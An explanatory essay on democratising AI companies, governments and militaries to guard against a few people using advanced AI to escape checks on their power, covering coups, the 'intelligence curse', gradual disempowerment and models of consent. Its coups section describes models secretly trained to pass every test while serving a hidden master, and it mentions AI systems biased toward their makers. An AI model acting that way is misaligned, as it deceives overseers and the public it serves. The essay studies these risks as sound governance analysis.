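# Democratising powerful institutions to reduce risks from transformative AI

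## What does it mean to democratise an institution, and what is it meant to prevent?

Democratising an institution means giving the people it affects a share in its decisions that its leaders cannot ignore. The idea is old. Parliaments took the power to tax away from kings, and German workers elect some members of large companies' supervisory boards. Since about 2023, several groups have proposed similar changes to the institutions that will own or command the most advanced artificial intelligence, because they fear that a handful of people could otherwise gain power that nobody else can check.

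Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since changed its name, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It meant a far bigger change than loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" suggests, though people new to the definition often confuse the two. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. It's less clear how anyone would recognise such a change while it was under way. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that even if AI came to outperform people in a wide array of jobs, it is far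 from obvious when the result would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. This vagueness matters little for the argument about power, which requires only that transformative AI can do work for which leaders now depend on large numbers of willing people.

### Concentrated misuse and its neighbours

Power concentration means that a small group gains large, unchecked power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a careers non-profit, describes the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Nobody is close to that today. No country earns more than a quarter of world output. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%, and even that overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of everything it buys from suppliers. Over two billion people live in electoral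 democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. AI might help a small group reach that extreme by seizing institutions, outgrowing them economically, or confusing everyone else about what is going on.

Concentrated misuse is the harm that the few people who control the most capable AI do with it. This can happen without extreme concentration of power. For example, a company's chief executive could use AI agents to spy on a hostile politician long before the company had any power to govern. Extreme concentration could also, in principle, occur without much misuse. 80,000 Hours grants that a ruling clique might make everybody rich, but still counts this as a loss because nearly all of humanity would have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. Democratisation therefore has two aims, preventing abuse and preserving people's say in decisions,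 and evidence that a reform serves one is not necessarily evidence that it serves the other.

Two other dangers are easy to confuse with concentrated misuse. Ordinary users might do great harm with widely available AI, for instance by designing a chemical weapon, and an AI system might act against everyone's wishes, including its makers'. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed "misuse for destruction", "misuse for seizing power" and "autonomy risks" as separate concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*.

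The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. If a single organisation keeps a dangerous model to itself, terrorists will find the model harder to use, but that organisation will have a capability that nobody else has. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a 2026 essay, argues that giving more people a say before consequential decisions is the remedy both for humans losing control of AI and for governments losing sovereignty. That seems plausible for the decision to build or release a risky system, which a wider group might well refuse. Once the system is running and ignoring its operators, the problem is largely technical and a wider vote helps much less.

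(The boundaries aren't perfectly clean, either. An AI system that somebody has secretly trained to serve one executive would look, from outside, a lot like an AI system with aims of its own, and 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both.)

### Four things that people call democratising AI

A reader who goes looking for "democratising AI" will mostly find companies that promise to put AI in everybody's hands. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted out what AI companies and commentators meant by the phrase and arrived at four senses:

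1. Democratising use makes AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft and Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, both advertised their products in these terms.
2. Democratising development lets more people help to design and build AI. Over 1,000 volunteers, for example, spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
3. Democratising profits spreads the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year in which they exceeded a substantial fraction of world output, such as 1%.
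4. Democratising governance spreads influence over the decisions themselves: who may build, use and share AI, and on what terms.

Divya Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* uses the same four headings, with "benefits" in place of "profits", and argues that use and development will make very little progress without investment in benefits and governance. Siddarth also co-wrote the paper by Seger and colleagues, so this is weaker corroboration than it looks.

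The four senses can conflict. Suppose an AI tool for discovering drugs would help pharmaceutical researchers a lot and most other people only a little, but anyone who had it could use it to find new toxins. Democratising use would mean giving it to everybody. But the public, after hearing the evidence, might prefer to keep it in a few licensed laboratories and make the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them. Democratising governance would then mean respecting that preference, which would require restricting use and probably development as well.

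Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance takes precedence over wider access and shared profits. They consider access and profit-sharing good only insofar as these fit the interests and values of the people affected, and they see a democratic process as the way to find out whether they do. A libertarian will reject this premise and say that people should choose for themselves which AI to use, so long as they harm nobody else. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) accept most of the libertarian view, but reserve collective decisions for cases with systemic effects, significant harm to third parties, or a wide gap between what people choose in the moment and what they would choose on reflection. They think the case for public control is strongest where outsiders bear the consequences, cannot reasonably opt out, and have enough at stake to justify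 the time and effort of a democratic process. A government's use of military AI against its own citizens would meet all of those conditions.

The four senses involve three different things that a person can hold. Access is permission to use an AI system. Income rights are a claim on profits or dividends. Control rights are the power to decide, veto, appoint or dismiss. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once wrote that he wanted the benefits of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), access to it and its governance to be widely and fairly shared, which covers all three. In practice, a person can easily have one without the others. A company could comply fully with the Windfall Clause, pay out a fortune, and still make every decision itself. A chatbot subscriber has access until the company withdraws it, and never learns what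 the company does with the models it does not release.

Even giving a model away does not settle who makes decisions about it. Stability AI itself decided to release Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, defended the release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he did not say how, or by whom, such an important decision should be made.

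The proposed safeguard against concentrated misuse is to democratise governance, which means spreading control rights more widely. Spreading access to AI and income more widely can support this, but neither lets anyone stop a decision. Access can help with oversight, for example, because an auditor without capable AI may not be able to follow what a company is doing.

### The institutions in question

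Control rights are always rights over some particular institution, and the proposals concern several quite different ones.

- Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, control what the models can do, whose instructions they follow and who may use them.
- Executives and armed forces control the use of force and the daily enforcement of the law, including which AI systems soldiers and officials work with.
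- Legislatures and courts control what the law is, how governments may spend public money, and whether a company or a government has broken the rules.
- Public funds control investments. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the online essay series The Intelligence Curse, suggest a state-owned fund with stakes in highly automated companies that would have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens.
- International bodies control whatever states have handed to them, which for AI could include technical standards, inspections or a jointly run project.

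What democratising an institution involves depends on how much control the public already has over it. Most AI companies have never given the public a vote on anything, so any control right would be new. An elected government already answers to voters, a legislature and courts, so the worry is that those checks will stop working. Drago and Laine fear that an executive using AI will move so much faster than courts and legislatures that it becomes the only arbiter left. A citizen who receives a dividend from one of the public funds in the list has an income right, but gains control only if citizens also have some say over how the fund votes its shares.

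### Measuring how much power has moved

Institutions often claim to have involved the public, and the Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues offers a way to tell how much power they gave up. It is modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The framework starts with a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management, that can decide some matter without anybody's approval. It defines a democratic process as any collective procedure that treats its participants as equals at an essential stage. This includes elections and citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lottery to mirror the population hear evidence and deliberate before they recommend or decide. The level depends on which tasks have passed from the authority to the democratic process.

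| Level | What the public process does | What the authority keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The whole decision |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Freedom to interpret the advice or drop it |
| L2 | Specifies a complete decision, which takes effect by default | A power to amend or veto, under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The choice of when to ask, and what |
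| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition occurs | The design of the arrangement, which it commits to in advance |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run, within a system of checks and balances | Nothing within that field of decisions |

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, has a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. A defence ministry wants to buy the model with its safeguards removed. Larkspur selects 300 citizens by lottery and asks them whether to make the sale.

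In the L1 version of the story, Larkspur holds a consultation in which citizens hear experts for two weekends and write a report advising against the sale. Management reads the report and sells anyway, without breaking any promise.

In another version, the citizens vote on a fully drafted rule, "no sale without safeguards", which takes effect after 30 days unless two thirds of Larkspur's directors veto it and publish their reasons. This is L2. The directors can still get their way, but they have to act openly, and the rule takes effect if they do nothing. If management could override the vote at any time and for any reason, the vote would only be advice and the arrangement would be L1, whatever Larkspur called it.

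In the last version, L3, the vote is binding. Larkspur must follow the rule unless it turns out to be illegal or technically impossible, and the directors cannot veto it.

Even the binding vote leaves a serious gap in protection against concentrated misuse, because at L3 Larkspur still chooses whether to hold a vote. An executive who plans to use the model against political opponents is very unlikely to ask 300 citizens first. L4 narrows the gap, because a condition such as "before any sale to an armed force" would start the process without management's consent. This helps only if someone outside management can tell that the condition has been met.

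A level also applies to only one area of decisions at a time. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions when it reviews the company's rulings on individual posts, so Ovadya and colleagues place it at L4 for those decisions. Its opinions on Meta's broader policies are advisory, which puts them at L1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so even its L4 powers are not a transfer of power to a representative panel. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot, arguably reached L1. Anthropic reworked the principles, trained a research model on them, and used one clause in training a released model.

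Under the framework, a higher level is not always better. It has separate questions about quality: whether the participants represent the public and know enough, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can bind itself technically and legally. A badly informed assembly with binding powers can lock an institution into a bad decision. If Larkspur promises to obey a vote, that promise is only as reliable as the safeguards against breaking it.

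### Who has proposed this

No founding text exists. The proposals come from separate groups with somewhat different worries, and they often mean different institutions.

Drago and Laine make the most direct case for democratising institutions as a safeguard against concentrated power. It is part of a programme they call "avert, diffuse, democratize". The institutions they have in mind are mostly governments, and they want campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption law, and faster courts and legislatures.

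Political theorists came to the subject from the study of citizens' assemblies. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for governing AI through citizens chosen by lot. Later that year, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas blamed the reversal partly on the board's lack of legitimacy, since four people had made the decision and never properly explained it. According to an article on the Democracy Without Borders site, they proposed replacing or supplementing the appointed directors with a global citizens' assembly. Legitimacy may well have been part of the board's trouble, but the episode is weak evidence that an assembly would have prevailed, because even a board that everyone accepts as legitimate can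 lose to the people who control the money and the talent.

Other proposals come from organisations that specialise in designing public participation. The Collective Intelligence Project, where Siddarth works, addresses the structure of AI companies in *Shared Code*. Connected by Data and Iswe have promoted a global citizens' assembly on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* contrasts this idea with the rivalry between states.

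These groups overlap less than one might expect with the people who study how AI could help someone seize power. 80,000 Hours' list of policies for distributing power over AI includes better contracts between AI companies and governments, wider access to capable models, data centres in more democracies, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. It does not include citizens' assemblies or votes for workers or the public.

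## How could advanced AI let a few people escape the checks on them?

Anyone who wants to do something large needs other people's help, and those people can refuse, strike, leak or resign. This check is easy to miss because a leader who expects a refusal usually doesn't give the order. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Rose Hadshar argues that AI workforces would let small groups do things on this scale without first convincing a large human team that the goal is at least acceptable.

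However, the number of people working on a project overstates how well they can check its leaders. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were making, so they could not object to its purpose. Only the smaller number who understand what an order is for can object to that purpose. To remove the check, AI would have to replace just those people, and much of their work is desk work.

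### What changes when AI does the work

Suppose an executive at Larkspur, the hypothetical company whose model is very good at hacking into networks, wants to spy on a politician who plans to break the company up. Today he needs engineers to switch off the model's safeguards, someone to run the operation, and security staff to ignore the logs, and any of them could call a journalist.

Suppose AI takes over Larkspur's work in stages. The Intelligence Curse predicts "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring at entry level and then lay people off from the bottom upward. At first this barely weakens the check, because the senior engineers who would have to carry out the order still work there. But their refusal matters less once AI can finish the job after they resign. Later only managers remain, each overseeing many AI agents, and they can still leak what they see. Eventually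 the executive gives the order directly to the agents, and no one else needs to know.

The same could happen in a ministry. If a minister tells tax inspectors to harass the opposition's donors, officials can demand the order in writing, work slowly, or warn a court. If AI selects the cases, drafts the letters and answers the appeals, the minister needs only the few people who configure it. Even if the law on tax inspections stayed the same, the staff who would have noticed the minister breaking it would be gone, and courts and auditors would need another way to find out.

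The stakes are highest in the army, because a government that has lost every other kind of support can still rule by force if its troops obey. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but autonomous weapons would refuse only if someone had built them to. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave a 30% chance that some G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. An army without soldiers would need much more than one such system, including machines to guard buildings, drive lorries and repair other machines. So armies will probably lose the check that human soldiers provide later than offices lose the check from their staff, unless a war or an arms race speeds up automation.

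Replacing people with AI doesn't by itself remove these checks. A model could also refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than a frightened junior official, and Hadshar counts training AI to follow the law among the promising remedies. But the people who train the model decide which orders it refuses, so the refusals protect nobody if the same executive or minister controls the training. A check that once depended on the consciences of thousands of people would then depend on whoever writes the model's instructions and whoever can verify them. Much of the case for democratising AI companies concerns who those people should be and who can overrule them.

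### Seizing an institution

The first of Hadshar's three routes to extreme power is seizing existing institutions, and it can already take surprisingly few people to seize a government. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, cited in the profile, sees coups as coordination games that plotters can win by preventing everyone else from organising against them. Other forces may stay in their barracks because they fear bloodshed, or because they can't tell what is happening until it's over. So even ten soldiers needed mass cooperation, in the sense that many other people had to do nothing. AI could help plotters by doing their work and by making it harder for others to organise.

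Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. This record counts in favour of existing institutions, but it comes from a time when every plot needed people to carry it out.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI might change this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation. They are most worried about the following:

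- **Open loyalty to one person.** A military might train its AI systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. Whoever holds that office could then turn the systems on the legislature. This flaw is at least visible, so a legislature could forbid it in advance.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody might train a model to behave as intended in every test while it serves a hidden master. If that model then helps to build its successors, the loyalty could spread into systems that governments and armies adopt years later.
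- **Exclusive access.** If only a few people can use the strongest systems, nobody else has comparable help with strategy or computer security, or with working out what those few people are up to.

Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, which shows that secret loyalty is possible in principle. 80,000 Hours notes that these objectives have so far been basic and easy to detect. Detection might keep up as hidden objectives become more sophisticated, since an auditor can test a model in many situations, examine its internals, and search its training data for anything suspicious. But the company must give the auditor access, and the auditor may also need AI about as good as the company's own, so secret loyalty is more dangerous when only the company can use its best AI.

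Even a successful coup would not give its leaders control over all of the world's important decisions, because no single government makes them all. But it would give them a base for gaining more power, especially if their country also led in AI.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Besides wanting votes, an elected government has a financial reason to look after its citizens. Healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that AI would remove this reason. They compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A state funded by oil gains little by building schools, because it needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to port.

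The argument goes step by step. AI does a job more cheaply than a person, so companies stop hiring people. Wages fall, and income tax falls with them. Companies that build or use AI earn more, and the state taxes those companies instead. Spending on education or unemployment support now brings the state no return, and a state that spends the money anyway may fall behind one that doesn't. Citizens meanwhile can't bargain by withholding work that nobody needs. (The same logic applies to employers. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and laundry because they were desperate for engineers, and would have no reason to offer them to people they no longer wanted to hire.)

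Governments with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote two scholars of oil states, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies with a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. A regime that hands out benefits under threat can also take them back once the threat has passed.

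Norway is the happier example. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. When it found oil, it already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service with little corruption. This fits a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. An optimist could argue that an established democracy would also stay democratic after developing advanced AI.

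However, Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75% for Saudi Arabia, so its government still needs an ordinary economy full of working people. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can cope with a large windfall, but much weaker evidence that they would last in a country where hardly anyone's work was worth taxing.

The analogy with oil is imperfect in other ways, some of which make AI look worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia has been trying to do, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, whereas AI and robots might do all of that.

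Unlike an oil field, however, AI can be copied. If a dozen companies sell similar AI, competition will push down the price, and much of the gain will go to customers rather than to the companies or the states that tax them. Oil states also sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere, whereas it isn't obvious who would buy what a fully automated world economy produced. The Intelligence Curse acknowledges that people now matter to markets as consumers as well as producers, but answers that companies and states could trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves and produce whatever their owners wanted. That's coherent, but it requires far more complete automation than the argument about taxes, which applies once wages become a minor source of public money.

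A company or country might also grow so rich that existing institutions couldn't enforce a decision against it. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so a monopoly on AI that could replace this labour might bring in an enormous income. 80,000 Hours treats this possibility as speculative and says that, to outgrow everyone else combined, one actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country is near half of world output, so an actor would need a monopoly on AI well before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

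### Keeping everyone else in the dark

Most people, including most of those who are powerful today, would lose out if a few people escaped the checks on them. They have good reason to unite against this, provided they can recognise the threat in time. Interfering with their understanding is therefore a way for a small group to gain power, as well as a by-product of having it.

A company could also interfere with these checks deliberately, by concealing what its models can do or running a separate persuasion campaign for each member of a legislature. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Winning a debate or a donation is easier than persuading an electorate to act against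 its own interests over several years while opponents argue back. Still, it is now hard to argue that AI persuasion is too weak to matter.

Interference can also be unintentional. People may come to rely on AI advisers whose training has biased them slightly towards the company that built them. In the profile's fictional scenario, a US president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Official economic models, which run on one of those companies' systems, predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and to China overtaking the US. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, usually less advanced versions of the same companies' models, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The proposal fails, although no one has broken a law.

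A country could keep holding elections and still look like a democracy while a few people escape the checks on their power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country where voters elect whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits, and are content because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

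*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact way to describe what these voters have lost. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Biased advisers make it harder for voters to see what is happening. Speed makes it harder for them to intervene, because an election every four years is a poor response to a change that takes four months. People can lose control in this sense even if no AI system or oligarch has gained it.

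### A version with no plotters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take that last possibility seriously, calling it "gradual disempowerment" and contrasting it with the abrupt takeovers that dominate discussion of AI safety. They distinguish two things that keep large social systems on people's side. One is explicit control, such as votes and consumer choices. The other is a looser kind of alignment that exists only because the systems can't function without people. A state, for example, needs taxpayers, and it needs security forces, who might disobey.

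AI can weaken both kinds of protection through ordinary decisions. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because a competitor has done so, a ministry automates its benefits office to clear a backlog, and a newspaper publishes AI-written articles because readers click on them. Each choice may be sensible and even popular. Together they produce an economy, a state and a culture that no longer depend on human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may then drift towards outcomes that people don't want and can't easily correct.

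The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment work through most of the same mechanisms, and neither requires a conspiracy. They differ on who ends up in charge. Under the intelligence curse, Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI and the states that tax them to hold power, at least for a while. In gradual disempowerment, the owners may eventually lose control too, because an owner who overrules the AI on every commercial decision will lose business to one who doesn't.

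A vote or a veto can stop a plotter, because a plot contains some step that an informed public would refuse, but it is much less clear that a vote would stop a drift in which each step makes voters better off. Citizens with a binding say over Larkspur might well approve every round of automation and share in the proceeds. But if they acted early, while employers and governments still needed them enough to agree, they could secure rights that don't depend on their usefulness.

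*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while society weakens around it. The objection has some merit, because frontier AI depends on power grids, chip factories, investors and courts that enforce contracts, and a society with failing institutions might not be able to sustain them all. The resulting economic breakdown would limit how far these scenarios could go, but it would be harmful in itself. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar breakdown in which people who must compete with AI stop investing in their own skills, human productivity collapses, and total output could shrink instead of growing rapidly. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention.

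### Why power might stay spread out

Some of the preconditions for a concentration of power are already in place. Frontier AI is expensive, which keeps the number of serious competitors small. One estimate put the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $480 million. Companies also use some models internally without releasing them to the public. And developers take the prospect of automated AI research seriously enough to plan for it. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy names autonomous AI research and development among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

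If AI can do AI research, the leading company's models can build better models, which build better ones again, and a small lead might become a huge one. This feedback loop could also be weak, because experiments take time and chips however clever the researcher, and the easiest improvements may run out. In that case, competitors would catch up before any developer got far ahead, and customers could choose among several strong models.

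Open models, which anyone can download and run, would help to spread power if they stayed only months behind the best closed ones. How much they would help depends on the speed of progress. If the amount of useful AI work that a given budget buys doubles every year, a leader who is six months ahead gets about 1.4 times as much work for the same money as a rival. If a feedback loop makes that amount double every month, the same lead gets the leader 64 times as much. Running even a free model also takes chips, and someone who can afford ten can't run as many copies as someone who owns a million.

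Voters, journalists, courts and rival businesses will also fight to keep the power they have, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that ordinary regulation might be enough to share out the gains from automation and prevent the misuse of large AI workforces. The industrial revolution offers some support for this view. According to Carvalho, advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, so institutions did adapt to a vast technological change, but under pressure from workers whom factories needed and governments feared. Carvalho also thinks that rivalry between countries could instead lead governments to grant AI companies special legal treatment and then absorb them into the security state.

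Would-be autocrats might also hesitate to rely on AI that they don't trust. A model that doesn't reliably follow its makers' wishes would be of little help in taking power, and could act against the people who used it. This offers little reassurance, however, and their reason to hesitate disappears once the technical problem looks solved, even if it isn't.

Competition is the strongest of these arguments, but it addresses only part of the worry. Carvalho distinguishes the market power of AI companies, which depends on how hard it is to catch up with them, from the problem that elites no longer depend on workers, which could arise however easy it is to catch up. If ten AI companies were evenly matched, competition could prevent any one of them from dictating terms, but most people could still be left without work that anybody needs. A competitive market also doesn't restrain a government that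 can buy from all ten companies.

Evidence about the gap between companies therefore bears on coups and monopolies, and evidence about work and taxes bears on the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment. The main question about the gap is whether leads lengthen as AI does more of the research. Developers' own estimates of how much of their research AI performs are only a rough guide, because developers choose what to count, and an AI that writes most of the code may not be deciding which experiments to run. If AI's share of the research rose sharply while rivals and open models stayed equally close behind, the feedback loop would look weak. If the leader pulled further ahead each quarter while gaining market share, that would be evidence for Hadshar's fears.

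A company's executives can have access to more capable AI than the company releases to the public. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may be justified, but it's more worrying if legislators, courts and independent auditors can't use or inspect the model either, since they are the ones who would need to notice its misuse.

The Intelligence Curse proposes a test based on tax revenue. If rich countries' budgets start to look more like those of oil states, with AI companies in place of oil, the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A boom in profits could raise that share for a few years without making workers any less necessary, so a rise is stronger evidence if income from wages is shrinking at the same time. Strikes provide a blunter test. The oldest check on leaders still works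 as long as engineers, civil servants or soldiers can force them to change course by walking out.

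## Does spreading control over an institution make its misuse less likely?

A leader who can replace people's work with AI no longer needs their cooperation. Democratising the institution would mean that he still needs their permission. For this to make misuse less likely, all of the following have to be true:

- Misuse requires some decision that other people have the right to refuse.
- Enough of those people would refuse, and they wouldn't all give way for the same reason.
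- The refusal holds, because the leader can't get around it or would lose his position for trying.
- The institution can still do what it needs to do, including in an emergency.

### How many people have to agree

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company with the hacking model, adopts a rule that nobody may use the model against a target unless n named people all agree. The chief executive wants to spy on a politician, and each of the n people would consent with probability p. If they decide independently, the abuse goes ahead with probability pⁿ. Even if each person is as likely to consent as to refuse (p = 0.5), the abuse goes ahead only 12.5% of the time with three people and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

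That is too optimistic, because people inside one institution rarely decide independently. Let c be the probability that a single cause sways all of them to allow the abuse. The abuse then goes ahead with probability c + (1 − c)pⁿ, which never falls below c however many people Larkspur adds. If c is 10%, three people let the abuse through about 21% of the time, and ten or even a thousand people let it through about 10% of the time.

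A single cause could sway all ten people. The chief executive may have picked them all, their bonuses may depend on the same share price, or they may all read the same AI-written threat assessment. The tenth person asked will also find it harder to refuse after nine colleagues have agreed. Independence therefore matters as much as number, and a judge, a union official and a citizen chosen by lottery might protect the politician better than ten directors would. If c is 2% for the three outsiders and 20% for the directors, the outsiders let through 14% of abuses and the directors 20%.

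Vetoes also stop things that ought to happen. Imagine that criminals are attacking a hospital network, and Larkspur needs to use the same model to shut down the attackers' servers. If each of ten people would approve this with probability 0.9, and any one of them can block it, Larkspur gets to act only 35% of the time. A less demanding rule does much better:

| Approvals needed out of ten | Abuse goes ahead (p = 0.5) | Defence goes ahead (p = 0.9) |
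|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 9 | 1% | 74% |
| 8 | 5% | 93% |
| 7 | 17% | 99% |

These figures again depend on independence, and also on people being able to tell the two cases apart. An executive who wants to spy on a politician will say he is defending the company against foreign hackers. If the ten people believe him, they will approve the abuse as readily as they would a real defence, whatever the voting rule. Control rights are therefore of little use to people without access to the facts.

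The effect of spreading control also depends on whether each person gets a veto or the power to run the model alone. Suppose that each of ten people has a 5% chance of wanting to misuse the model over some period. If all ten must agree, misuse is extremely unlikely. If any of the ten can run the model alone, the chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% if only one person had the password. Somebody might call either arrangement democratisation, but the first makes Larkspur safer and the second makes it more dangerous.

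### What it costs to buy support

The model treats p as fixed, but leaders can change it by promoting people who say yes or by paying people to do so. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains when paying people is worthwhile. *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, summarises the theory in terms of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal role in choosing the leader and some prospect of joining the winning coalition. The winning coalition is a privileged group within the selectorate, the smallest whose support the leader needs to gain and keep office.

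Suppose the leader of a country of ten million adults has $1 billion to spend. He can build a water system worth $400 to every adult, or he can divide the money among his winning coalition. If he needs only 1,000 generals and businessmen, he can give each of them $1 million, and none of them will prefer the water system. If he needs five million voters, each would get only $200, so they are better off with the water system. With a coalition of 2.5 million, each member would get $400 either way. Real leaders do some of both, but as the coalition grows, private rewards become a worse way to keep its support.

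Supporters also consider what would happen to them if they deserted. If a leader draws 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million, and a challenger would draw a new 1,000 at random, a deserter has a one in a thousand chance of being in the new coalition, so she will tolerate a lot before deserting. If the winning coalition is half of the selectorate, her chance is one in two, and the leader can't count on her loyalty.

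Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that, by the same logic, oppressing people and confiscating their wealth makes sense for leaders with small coalitions, because they and their few supporters keep the proceeds. Under Larkspur's present rules, the chief executive might need the support of five directors, and giving each of them shares worth $20 million could well secure it. He couldn't buy the support of a few million voters that way. Since AI reduces the number of people leaders need in practice, the law would have to keep the coalition large.

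However, the theory predicts good treatment only for people whose support the leader might need. A government that relies on six million voters has strong reason to give them clean water, but very little to protect an unpopular minority of 50,000 or anybody abroad. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results came from a faulty way of controlling for democracy. The link between small coalitions and private rewards is plausible even without those results, but relying on the book's estimates of its strength would be rash.

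### The threat of removal

People who can't stop an abuse may still be able to punish it. If voters will throw out a leader who jails his opponents, he has a reason not to jail them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that a leader gains little by harshly suppressing a rival who may soon be able to do the same to him.

A right to dismiss leaders works against abuses that voters can see and that leave the next election intact. It works badly against a leader who expects his abuse to end elections altogether, because he has no future vote to fear. It is therefore fairly good protection against an AI company that slowly becomes careless with its power, but poor protection against a coup, unless somebody else can delay the coup long enough for voters to use that right.

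Voters may also decline to punish abuses by the state. *Violence Breeds Violence*, a draft workshop paper by Rivera Celestino (2012), describes how guerrilla attacks in Peru reduced support for President Alan García, although he had denounced the army's abuses. Similar attacks increased support for Alberto Fujimori, whose government tolerated grave crimes against rebels and indigenous people. In data from 49 democracies between 1981 and 2004, Rivera Celestino finds that higher murder rates are associated with more violations of people's physical safety by the state. He thinks that frightened citizens sometimes demand harsh policing, and that police sometimes use violence without orders.

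A frightened public is a good example of c in the consent model, because one emergency can change millions of minds at once. By contrast, the police violence suggests that automation could remove one source of repression, since AI that reliably obeyed the law might commit fewer unauthorised abuses than badly supervised officers do. But automation could also make deliberate repression easier to order.

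### Whether more people judge better

Some defenders of democracy make an epistemic case for it, arguing that larger groups get more things right. The classic version is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of 11 voters will then be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 100%.

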